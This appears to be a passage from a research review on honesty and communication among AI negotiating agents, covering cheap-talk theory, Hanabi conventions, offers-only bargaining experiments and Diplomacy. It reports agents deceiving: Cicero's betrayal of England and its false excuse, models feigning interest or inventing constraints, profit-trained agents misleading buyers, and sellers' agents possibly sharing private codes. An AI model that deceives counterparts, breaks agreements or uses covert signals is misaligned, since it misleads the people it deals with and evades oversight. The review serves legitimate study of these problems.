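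An auditor looking for private codes could therefore raise a false alarm after finding that an agent's messages correlate with its plans. An auditor who relies on simple correlation can also miss real communication. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on each round's payoffs, so over many rounds the second agent's actions don't correlate with the announcements, even though it uses every one. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message while holding everything else fixed and measuring how the receiver's choice changes. A marketplace could do this by rerunning a buyer's agent on the same listing with one field changed.

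### How much can a biased sender convey?

The senders discussed so far had no reason to mislead. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's and whose messages are cheap talk.

Suppose a garage's agent knows how much work a gearbox needs, a number ω between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The car owner's agent hears the garage's message and orders an amount of work a. The owner wants exactly the work needed, so the owner's loss is (a − ω)². The garage wants slightly more, by an amount b that both sides know, so its loss is (a − ω − b)².

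The owner can't rely on an exact number from the garage. If the owner took the number at face value, the garage would report ω + b. An owner who expects this will subtract b, which gives the garage a reason to add 2b, and so on. But the garage can credibly give a vaguer report. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender (here, the garage) divides the scale into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains ω.

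*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives a short derivation of how many intervals are possible. When the owner knows only the interval, the best order is its midpoint. If ω lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the garage must find the two midpoints equally good, or it would misreport cases near the boundary. Its ideal order, ω + b, must then lie halfway between them. Writing ℓᵢ for the length of interval i, this condition becomes:

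ℓᵢ₊₁ = ℓᵢ + 4b

With N intervals whose lengths add up to 1:

Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 when N = 3 and 1.2 when N = 4. The garage can therefore convey at most three distinct messages:

| Message | Work needed | Owner's order |
|---|---|---|
| "little" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
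| "moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "a lot" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If the gearbox needs 0.10, the garage would like an order of 0.15. Saying "little" produces an order of 0.067, which is 0.083 too low for the garage, while saying "moderate" produces 0.300, which is 0.15 too high, so the garage does better by telling the truth. High claims cover wide intervals because the garage is tempted to make them, so the owner can't learn much detail from them.

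The limit of three holds however large the vocabulary is. With 64 words, the garage would use some as synonyms, and its message would carry at most about 1.4 bits instead of 6. Cutting the vocabulary to three words loses no information in this equilibrium. Cutting it to two doesn't make the garage any more honest, and it raises the owner's average squared error by almost half, from 0.0159 to 0.0233.

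The number of usable messages falls quickly as interests diverge. Three are possible only when b is below 1/12, and two only when b is below 1/4. Above 1/4, the owner learns nothing from the garage. Even when b is small, the owner may learn nothing, because there is always another equilibrium in which the garage talks at random and the owner ignores it. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends the result to conversations with witnesses, where a larger effective bias also leaves fewer distinct messages.

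This garage wants only a little extra work, but a used-car seller usually wants the buyer to value the car more highly, whatever its condition. Every such seller would choose whichever word raises the price most, so the buyer would learn nothing from it. Changing the vocabulary would not help, so the buyer needs some way to check the seller's claims.

### Language models exaggerate by a constant amount

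Language models don't behave as the theorem predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the role of sender, with the bias b set to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The models saw the true value, both sides' payoffs and the bias, and could write any message.

With no prompting about strategy, the models announced the true value plus b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. At b = 0.12, the average score was 0.815 on a scale from 0 (messages carry no information) to 1 (messages reveal everything), excluding one model that often broke the required format. The most informative equilibrium would score 0.183. Asking the models to maximize their own payoff rather than to be honest made a negligible difference.

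Each of these numbers is false when b is above zero, and a receiver who believes the number will do exactly what the sender wants. But the exaggeration is so regular that an experienced receiver can subtract it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used as the receiver a statistical procedure fitted to the models' earlier messages, so it recovered the true value and the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. A coarse schema could make this correction harder. A buyer's agent can subtract 0.05 from a number, but it can't tell which gearboxes listed as "good" are worn ones that a seller has moved up a grade.

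Some of the models could produce the equilibrium messages when told how many intervals to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning never did. When the models were given an impossibly high number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash used the correct division instead in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it was sometimes working out the answer. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, so it may have been fitting intervals to whatever number it received.

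Against a receiver that has already learned the sender's habits, revealing everything lowers the sender's payoff by b², and vague messages lower it more. The models' behaviour was therefore also the choice with the better payoff, so these results don't show that the models prefer honesty to a higher payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say nothing in their experiment shows what the models would do if vagueness gave them a higher payoff. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theorem predicts, though they reveal less as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge.

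### Agents trained under conflict

Agents that learn by playing the game come closer to the theory's predictions. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in which agents learned Crawford and Sobel's game by trial and error and tended to convey less as the bias grew. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2021) used a modified sender-receiver game to vary how much the agents' interests conflicted. Agents trained with standard methods learned to communicate under partial conflict, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. Earlier studies that trained competing agents with such methods had reported only failures.

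*RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) varied how much information learning agents could send each other in the party game Werewolf. A few players are secretly werewolves, who kill villagers at night. By day everyone votes on whom to execute, and the villagers win if they execute every werewolf. Before voting, the players send signals with no set meaning. The table gives the capacity of each signal in bits and the villagers' win rates against werewolves who chose their victims at random.

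| Signal | 9 players: capacity | 9 players: villagers win | 21 players: capacity | 21 players: villagers win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4% | 0 | 42% |
| One two-valued symbol | 1 | 19% | 1 | 25% |
| One symbol with as many values as players | 3.2 | 21% | 4.4 | 72% |
| Nine two-valued symbols | 9 | 45% | 9 | 98% |
| As many symbols as players, each with that many values | 28.5 | 19% | 92.2 | 61% |

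Most of the channels helped, but the largest ones did worse than nine two-valued symbols. In the game with 21 players, a single two-valued symbol did worse than having no channel. Brandizzi and colleagues attribute that result to poor exploration during training and say they don't know why two-valued symbols work so well. A larger vocabulary lets agents say more but also gives them more possible codes to search. The pattern may depend on the task. In a predator-prey game, *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that larger vocabularies generally gave messages more influence over the agents that received them.

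The Werewolf results provide little evidence about deception, although lying is central when people play the game. Only the villagers learned. The werewolves followed fixed scripts because Brandizzi and colleagues expected a second group of learners to obscure how the villagers' language emerged. The researchers also left the meaning of the villagers' signals for later work.

### True hints with a second meaning

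In all these games the agents choose what their symbols mean. The rules of the card game Hanabi fix the meanings, so it is a good test of whether fixed meanings prevent private codes.

Hanabi players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, from 1 up to 5. They score a point for each card they place, up to 25. Each player sees the others' cards but not their own. A player can use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which names a colour or a number and must truthfully identify every matching card in the partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player tries to place a card that doesn't fit.

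Suppose the game has just begun and Alice tells Bob that his leftmost card is green. Taken literally, the hint means that this card is green and his others are not. The deck has ten green cards, three of which are 1s, and only a 1 can start the green stack. Ignoring the cards Bob can see in Alice's hand, playing the card has a 30% chance of success, so he should wait.

Now suppose Alice and Bob share a convention of naming a card's colour only if the card is playable, an example from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Bob can then infer that the card is a green 1 and play it at once. The convention lets him get about 1.7 more bits from the same true hint. If Bob follows the convention but Alice doesn't, and she only wanted to stop him discarding the single green 5, he will play the 5 and lose a life, although her hint was true.

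Some conventions are unrelated to a message's literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes one in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Requiring every message to be true and complete therefore doesn't prevent a private code if the sender can choose which true message to send. For example, two sellers' agents in a market could agree on a private meaning for listing the service history before the mileage.

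### Training agents to take hints literally

Off-belief learning is a way to train agents that don't rely on such conventions. It changes what an agent assumes about its partner's past moves. By Bayes' rule, Bob's belief about his hand after a hint is:

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) × P(hint | hand)

A convention affects Bob's inference through the last term. Suppose Alice names a colour only when the card is playable. She would then rarely have hinted green if Bob's green card were unplayable. In off-belief learning, Bob interprets the hint as if a random player had given it. A random player is equally likely to give the hint for any hand that matches it, so the hint only rules out hands that don't match.

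If the agent also assumed that its partner's future moves would be random, it would plan badly. Hu and colleagues therefore have it assume that past moves were random but that future moves will be good ones, made by players who read hints in the same literal way. Alice still learns to give useful hints because she can expect Bob to act well on the facts. The researchers prove that this procedure has a single solution for a given starting player, so agents trained separately by two companies should be compatible.

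Hu and colleagues first tested off-belief learning in a game where Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch on a lamp, which has no set meaning and uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Agents trained in the usual way used the lamp, but half of them took "on" to mean a cat and half a dog. When agents from separate training runs were paired, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10. The off-belief agents always removed the barrier and scored 5.

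In Hanabi, the agents could do better by reintroducing conventions in stages. A level 1 agent reads hints as if they came from a random player, a level 2 agent as if they came from a level 1 player, and so on. The table shows average scores in the two-player game. Clone Bot is a program trained to imitate human players, and Other-Play is an earlier method that blocks only some kinds of arbitrary convention.

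| Training method | With itself | With an agent from a separate run | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Giving up conventions lowered the score by about three points out of 25, but a level 1 agent played almost as well with an agent from another training run as with itself. An older set of agents scored 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other runs, though Hu and colleagues caution that this set used a different network design. Level 4 agents recovered nearly all the lost points because their conventions follow step by step from the literal meanings, so separate runs arrive at much the same ones.

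Reading hints literally lowers an agent's score when its partner uses conventions. The level 1 agent averaged only 10.83 with a partner that used number hints to mean "play this card".

Literal meanings also have to be part of the training procedure. Hu and colleagues warn that giving ordinary agents the literal interpretation as an extra input wouldn't work, because they would still develop conventions and the input would lose its meaning. A marketplace that publishes a dictionary for its schema faces the same problem if the agents keep learning from their profits.

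These experiments also don't show that the method works between opponents. Hanabi players share one score, and the rules require every hint to be true. But a buyer's agent that reads a seller's schema literally will believe any lie in it. Hu and colleagues leave games with conflicting interests to future work.

### Keeping English words attached to their meanings

Agents built from language models start with English words, which already have meanings. Further training on a reward can change how the agents use those words, a change researchers call language drift. It has happened to bargaining agents and to agents with no conflict of interest.

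*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studies language drift in a pair of translation agents. One agent translated a sentence into English, a second translated the English into another language, and training rewarded the pair for the quality of the final translation. The English drifted away from ordinary usage because the reward depended only on whether the second agent could produce a good translation from it.

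The researchers added two constraints. A language model scored how natural the English sounded, and a visual test rewarded sentences that matched the picture they were meant to describe. Using both worked best. The naturalness score alone isn't enough, because the two agents can use a fluent English sentence to mean something else. The picture ties the words to something outside the conversation, as a workshop test would for "worn". But the visual test can only check what the picture shows, so a photograph of a used car wouldn't help check a claim about its gearbox.

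## Are negotiating agents more honest when they can exchange only offers and agreements?

Agents can strike a deal without sentences if one proposes terms and the other accepts them or makes a counteroffer. An accepted offer binds the agent that made it, so it can't be false in the way that a claim such as "the gearbox is good" can. Agents that exchange only offers and acceptances therefore can't lie in the strict sense, but they may still mislead each other through the terms they ask for.

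In one of the grocery negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, the seller's agent asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price, though it would have accepted $1.29. A rule allowing only offers and agreements would have stopped the agent from calling the price fair, but not from asking for $1.95.

### Lying with a list of tasks

In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) analysed agents that tell each other very little. Each agent declares a list of tasks, such as letters to deliver, and the two agents then agree who does which. Either agent could do its own tasks alone, so a deal can only save work. An outside party enforces the deal.

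An agent can then lie only about its list of tasks. It can leave out a task it has, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call hiding, or add a phantom task that doesn't exist. It can also add a decoy, a fake task that it can make real on demand. For example, a postal agent that claimed a letter it didn't have could quickly write one if asked to produce it.

Suppose two delivery agents start from a post office on a circular road 8 km long. Agent 1 has letters for stop B, 1 km away in one direction, and stop F, 3 km away in the other. Agent 2 has a letter for stop E, on the far side of the circle. Each would travel 8 km to deliver its own letters, but a single circuit passes all three stops. No division of the letters saves distance for both agents, so they toss a fair coin and the loser drives the circuit, which means each travels 4 km on average.

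Suppose agent 1 hides its letter for B. It then appears to need only 6 km to reach F and return, so agent 2 can't expect it to accept an 8 km circuit. Agent 2 passes F on the way to E and can take the letter for F without travelling farther. They agree that agent 2 will deliver both letters, and agent 1 secretly goes to B and back. The lie cuts agent 1's journey from an expected 4 km to 2 km.

### Changing the deal so that hiding doesn't pay

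The remedy is to change which deals the agents may make. In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent does every declared task, and a weighted coin decides which agent that is. Let c₁ and c₂ be the distances that the agents would travel alone, according to their lists, and T the distance for all the declared tasks together. If agent 1 does everything with probability p, the expected savings are:

agent 1: c₁ − pT

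agent 2: c₂ − (1 − p)T

The agents choose the p that maximizes the product of these savings, a standard rule in bargaining theory. The two savings always add up to c₁ + c₂ − T, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives:

p = ½ + (c₁ − c₂) / 2T

If agent 1 hides the letter for B, then c₁ = 6, c₂ = 8 and T = 8, so p is 3/8. Agent 1 drives the circuit less often, but whenever it wins the toss it still has to make the secret 2 km trip.

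| Agent 1 declares | Type of deal | Who drives | Agent 1's expected distance | Agent 2's expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and F (true) | Letters shared out | Fair coin | 4 km | 4 km |
| F only | Letters shared out | Agent 2 takes E and F | 2 km | 8 km |
| B and F (true) | All-or-nothing | Fair coin | 4 km | 4 km |
| F only | All-or-nothing | Agent 1 takes E and F with probability 3/8 | 4.25 km | 5 km |

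Under the new rule, lying leaves agent 1 a quarter of a kilometre worse off, even though nobody inspected its mailbag and it can send the same messages as before.

Deterring phantom tasks does require inspection. Under all-or-nothing deals, an agent that invents a letter may have to hand it over to the other agent, who would find that it doesn't exist. A large enough penalty then makes the lie unprofitable.

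Inspection can't expose a decoy because the letter exists by the time anyone checks for it. A decoy helps agent 1 when the extra stop is on its own route but would require a detour from the best combined route. The decoy then raises T and leaves c₁ unchanged. If agent 1 already has the longer list, this lowers its chance of doing all the work under the formula. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that beneficial decoys often exist in such settings, and that an agent can use them without full information about the other agent's tasks.

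Decoys don't help in what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call concave domains, where adding a task to a longer list never costs more than adding it to a shorter list contained in it. Sending faxes is an example if the only cost is connecting to each destination. In a concave domain, a decoy adds at least as much to agent 1's declared cost as to the combined cost, so p can't fall. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that with all-or-nothing deals in these domains, no lie about the task list benefits the agent telling it.

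These strong results depend on the kind of problem. Zlotkin and Rosenschein warn that a mechanism may lose its properties in settings where agents' goals can conflict with each other. The used-car sale is one, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. A coin toss over who does the work also has no obvious counterpart in a dispute over the condition of a gearbox.

### Bargainers that learned to feign interest

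Researchers began training neural networks to bargain in English in the 2010s. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two agents divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations and then practised for reward.

Some agents learned to show interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, such as a hat, so that they could later give it up as a supposed concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The hat resembles a decoy, and an agent that unexpectedly receives it can simply keep it. The tactic also doesn't require words, since an agent limited to offers could ask for the hat in its first offer and drop it in the second.

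In *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, Elias, Liu and Wang had language models such as GPT-4 play the game. They found examples of models using the same trick, feigning interest in worthless items, without being told to deceive. These examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

Lewis and colleagues also found that the agents' English drifted from human usage when both agents kept learning from each other, so they held one agent fixed while the other trained. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) offered another solution. One component of its agent chooses a coarse act such as "propose(price=50)", and another turns the act into English. Reward training can then improve the choice of acts without corrupting the sentences.

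Separating strategy from wording also makes it easier to see what the wording adds. He et al. illustrate the act of proposing $50 with a sentence that also calls the bike brand new. The strategy sets only the price, and the step that turns it into English adds the claim about the bike's condition. A platform that passed on only the act would block that claim whether it was true or false.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, also from 2018, by Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, compared offers directly with cheap talk. Pairs of agents divided a pool of items and could send both proposals, which took effect if the other agent accepted, and strings of symbols, which had no set meaning and were not binding. Agents rewarded only for their own share learned to negotiate fairly with proposals but couldn't make effective use of the symbols. Agents rewarded for the pair's total did learn to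 use them.

The selfish agents would therefore have lost little under an offers-only rule, which is roughly what Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk suggests for agents with strongly opposed interests. But those agents had to invent a language from scratch while competing. Language models already share English, so they could lose more under such a rule.

### Language models that exchange only numbers

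*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the largest direct test so far. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate the quantity of a product and the total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Customers will want about 80 units if demand is high and about 40 if it is low. Only the buyer knows which, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds and earn nothing if they fail to agree. Delay also reduces a deal's value, at rates both agents know.

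Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiate against a copy of itself. In one arm, the agents could send messages along with their offers. In the other, they could only make, accept or reject numeric offers. Each arm had 2,160 negotiations. Efficiency in the table is the agents' joint profit as a share of the maximum possible, before any discount for delay.

| Models | Agreement with text | Agreement with numbers only | Efficiency with text | Efficiency with numbers only |
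|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 98.9% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Strongest from each company | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |

Removing text did little damage overall. The strongest models still reached a deal every time and lost only 0.6 percentage points of efficiency, but the weakest models failed to reach a deal about three times as often. Negotiations also became slightly longer, averaging 3.15 rounds instead of 2.98.

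The effect on who gained was less consistent. The buyer's average share of the profit across all nine models barely changed, from 53.5% to 54.8%, but it rose for some models and fell for others.

| Model | Buyer's share with text | Buyer's share with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
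| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% |

The changes for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max are small enough to be due to chance. Text favoured the seller with OpenAI's two smaller models and the buyer with the two Gemini models. A marketplace that banned text would therefore shift money between buyers and sellers, in a direction that depends on which models they use.

The OpenAI figures could reflect confusion among buyers as well as persuasion by sellers. When GPT-4o-mini agents could exchange text, buyers accepted contracts that would lose them money in about a third of deals, which pulls down the average buyer's share. Liang and Xu trace these losses to arithmetic that the agents never checked. Persuasion and confusion are hard to separate without knowing how the sellers' messages affected the buyers' reasoning.

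The numbers-only arm measured agreement, efficiency, speed and the division of profit, but not honesty, so it can't show whether the agents misled each other less.

### Most of the disclosures were true

To examine honesty in the arm with text, Liang and Xu had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify what buyers disclosed about their demand. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller will then think there is less profit to share.

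| What the buyer's message did | High-demand buyers | Low-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully stated or implied its demand | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Gave no information about it | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Posed as the other type | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Even the buyers with a motive to lie made twelve true disclosures for every false one. A ban on text would have removed both. Losing the true ones may explain part of the lost efficiency, since a seller that doesn't know the buyer's demand has to find the right quantity by trial and error.

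When the classifier could also read the agents' private reasoning, it judged that high-demand buyers were posing as low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns. The two classifications used different categories, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the gap suggests that buyers sometimes posed as low-demand without saying anything false in their messages, perhaps through the offers themselves.

Other kinds of misleading talk were more common. The classifier found an appeal to fairness alongside purely self-interested private reasoning in 56.5% of all buyer and seller turns, and a claim about a nonexistent constraint in 9.4%. Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory because no human annotators validated them. The fairness figure in particular is a weak sign of deception, since an agent can want a good price and also propose a fair one. An offers-only rule would remove the fairness appeals and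 the invented constraints, because both need words.

### How much does it cost to lie with an offer?

A high-demand buyer can still act like a low-demand one, but only by ordering fewer units than it wants. In the arm with text, buyers that made the first offer asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so the quantity revealed their demand almost completely.

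This is expensive if the seller accepts. With high demand, a contract for 80 units gives the two sides an expected joint profit of about $2,161. With low demand, a contract for 40 units gives them about $961. Suppose the seller always takes a fraction s of the profit that it believes is available. An honest high-demand buyer then keeps:

(1 − s) × 2,161

A high-demand buyer that imitates a low-demand one gets only 40 units. It sells them all for $2,400, and pays the seller's costs of $1,200 plus the seller's fraction of $961. It keeps:

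1,200 − 961s

Imitation pays the buyer more than honesty only if the seller's share of the profit (s) is above 0.80. With an even split, the buyer earns about $1,080 by being honest and about $720 by imitating. When the seller was the more patient side, it should in theory have received about 87% of the profit, enough to make imitation worthwhile. But the language-model sellers settled for about 60%, so a full imitation would usually have earned the buyer less than honesty.

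By contrast, a buyer gives up nothing by writing that its demand is weak, so in this market it is harder to lie with offers than with words. The advantage is smaller for partial lies, because a buyer can also understate its demand by ordering a few units less. In the text arm, high-demand buyers ended up with 7.1% less than the ideal quantity on average. Liang and Xu point out that this is consistent with buyers posing as low-demand but doesn't prove it.

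The calculation also depends on the buyer having to give something up in order to lie. But the used-car seller's agent gives up very little by opening at $9,800 for a car worth $6,000. If the buyer refuses, the agent can lower the price in the next round, and the high opening price may already have suggested that the car is in good condition.

### Text bargainers compared with offer-only bargainers

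Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, also ran the same negotiation with and without text. The agents bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept $225,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against themselves 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with earlier ones from people.

The median price differed by at most $500 between the two formats for every model. People settled at $230,000, the midpoint, in both. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum, in both. Their sellers tended to reveal that minimum early, even when they could send only numbers.

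When they could send text, some agents invented an alternative to the deal, such as another interested buyer. GPT-o4-mini did this 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. An offers-only rule makes this lie impossible. The median price was almost the same without it, but a lie this rare could hardly have moved the median, so this doesn't show that the lie was harmless when an agent used it.

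In the grocery negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the agents could always exchange text, and those that knew both price limits tended to mislead or withhold information but seldom lied outright. Agents behaved similarly when each side knew only its own limit. In one of these negotiations, a seller running Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its costs twice and claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

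The receivers were more trusting when they knew less than the other side. On a scale from 0 (complete distrust) to 4 (complete trust), uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 against an informed opponent. When both sides had private information, most scored below 2. Yet the informed agents usually got the worse price. Removing text messages might therefore have changed the honesty scores a lot and the prices very little, but nobody has run these negotiations without them.

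### Training for profit changes the offers

Businesses that use negotiating agents can train them further after release, based on how much money they make. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way using two training methods. They trained it as a buyer against a fixed seller, as a seller against a fixed buyer, and in both roles at once.

The price changes below are fractions of the gap between the two sides' limits. They come from the condition each agent trained in, where the agent knew both limits and its opponent knew only its own limit.

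| Agent trained | Change in price | Change in its honesty score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | down by 0.45 | down by 0.35 |
| Seller | up by 0.35 to 0.47 | down by up to 0.72 |

With one training method, the trained seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on a typical deal.

The wording of the messages explains little of this. In an example from the model trained in both roles, the agent wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, but its offers moved past the other side's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the harm comes more from the offers than from the language. The judge that scored honesty read the whole negotiation, including the prices, so part of the fall in honesty scores may reflect harder bargaining rather than less truthful messages.

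A hard limit on the price that buyer could accept would have protected it, but an offers-only rule would have done little to help. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of this kind on prices. In their negotiations with text, the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, even though they were instructed not to, while the strongest models never did.

### Promises as contracts in Diplomacy

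The offers discussed so far take effect as soon as the other side accepts. But many agreements concern what each side will do later, so an agent can accept and then fail to deliver. The board game Diplomacy is good for studying such promises. Seven players control the armies and fleets of European powers. They negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret, and reveal them all at once. A player usually needs another's support to capture territory, but the rules don't make anyone keep a promise.

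In 2022, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents had no free text at all. They could only agree on contracts, each of which limits the moves that two players may make in the coming turn. The researchers tried two protocols:

- **Mutual Proposal.** Each player tells every other player whether it proposes peace, meaning that neither will attack the other. If both propose it, the contract holds.
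- **Propose-Choose.** Each player first suggests a specific joint plan to every other player, naming the moves that both would make. Players then choose among the plans on the table, and a contract holds only if both players choose it.

An agent decides what to propose by simulating how the game might continue with and without the contract and comparing how well it would do in each case. Agents that could make binding contracts beat agents that couldn't communicate, so a very small vocabulary was enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

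Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" signs a contract and then picks its moves as if it had never signed. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract and chooses the moves that best exploit this. Conditional Deviators did considerably better than the honest negotiators around them. Each contract was unambiguous and both sides understood it, but this did not protect honest agents from a partner who ignored it.

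The researchers tested two defences. Some agents stopped making contracts with any player that had broken one with them. Others, called Sanctioning agents, also changed their play to reduce the offender's prospects for the rest of the game. Both responses reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, and sanctions worked better.

The hardest test of the sanctions was a deviator that could adapt to them. This "Learned Deviator" broke a contract only when the immediate gain was large and the victim had little power left to retaliate, which in practice meant late in the game. The sanctions led it to keep more than 99.7% of its contracts, but it still slightly outperformed the Sanctioning agents.

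Two features of Diplomacy make this possible. Every player sees all the moves at the end of the turn, so a broken contract is obvious at once. After most breaches, the victim also has many turns left to retaliate. By contrast, the buyer of a used car may take months to discover a worn gearbox and may never deal with that seller again. Sanctions can also harm the agent that imposes them, so agents that learn from their results may stop imposing them. Kramár and colleagues suggest that reputation systems or repeated games may be needed to sustain cooperation.

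### Cicero's promises in free text

Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that researchers at Meta also published in 2022, negotiates with people in ordinary English. It played 40 games in an online league, scored more than double the human players' average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero's designers tried to make its messages honest by tying them to its plans. A planning component chooses moves for Cicero and predicts moves for the player it is talking to. A language model then writes a message that fits those moves. The designers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke with.

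Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this description in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. Once England trusted it, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an honest promise. Cicero's messages were meant to match its plan when it wrote them, but it kept revising the plan during the conversation, so a promise could be sincere when sent and no longer hold a few minutes later. That defence fits an alliance that Cicero later abandoned better than it fits the North Sea case, where Cicero made its agreement with Germany before it wrote to England. England lost out whether or not the promise was sincere, but a record of the moves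 Cicero was planning when it wrote to England would be better evidence of its honesty than the messages are.

Park and colleagues also report that after a technical failure took Cicero offline for about ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Basing Cicero's messages on its planned moves could not have prevented this false message, because it had nothing to do with the game. Agents using the contract protocols of Kramár and colleagues cannot send such a message.

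Deception doesn't seem to have been the main source of Cicero's success. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They converted messages into a structured representation of their meaning, which separated statements about moves from general conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was poor at both deceiving and persuading them, so Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute its victories to strategy. This is compatible with the examples of deception that Park and colleagues collected, because an agent can deceive sometimes without being good at it or depending on it to win.

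Free text also made the dispute harder to resolve. "I'll defend you" doesn't specify which fleet will move where, or for how many turns the promise holds. Under a contract, England could have checked France's moves at the end of the turn against a list of the moves France had ruled out.

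## If an agent can say only what it can prove, what can it hide?

Unlike a Diplomacy player, who can check a claim at the end of the turn, a used-car buyer needs the proof to come with the message. If agents can make only verifiable claims, the seller's agent can still leave the accident field blank, and the buyer's agent has to decide how to interpret the blank.

### Why silence should give the worst cars away

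The classic answer is an argument economists call unravelling, which appeared in two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 thousand dollars. Every seller knows their car's value and has a certificate that proves it. Buyers compete, so they pay whatever they expect a car to be worth.

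If nobody shows a certificate, the average car is worth 3 and buyers pay 3. The sellers of cars worth 4 and 5 then do better by showing proof. Once they have left the silent group, the remaining cars average only 2, and so on:

| Cars whose sellers stay silent | Price of a silent car | Sellers who now gain by showing proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
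| 1 | 1 | none |

Only the seller of the worst car stays silent, so the buyer can infer exactly what that car is worth. The steps don't have to happen one after another, because a buyer who has thought them through will pay 1 from the start for a car whose seller stays silent.

If this worked everywhere, a designer would only have to make sure that claims are true, and omission would take care of itself. But the argument needs all of the following:

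- The seller has proof, and the buyer knows it does.
- Showing the proof costs nothing.
- The buyer knows what the seller wants, and so knows which value is "the worst".
- The buyer's response changes with every change in its estimate, as a price does.
- The seller can prove the whole fact, rather than show a few pieces of evidence that it picked.
- The buyer follows the reasoning, and the seller expects it to.

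### Sellers with nothing to show

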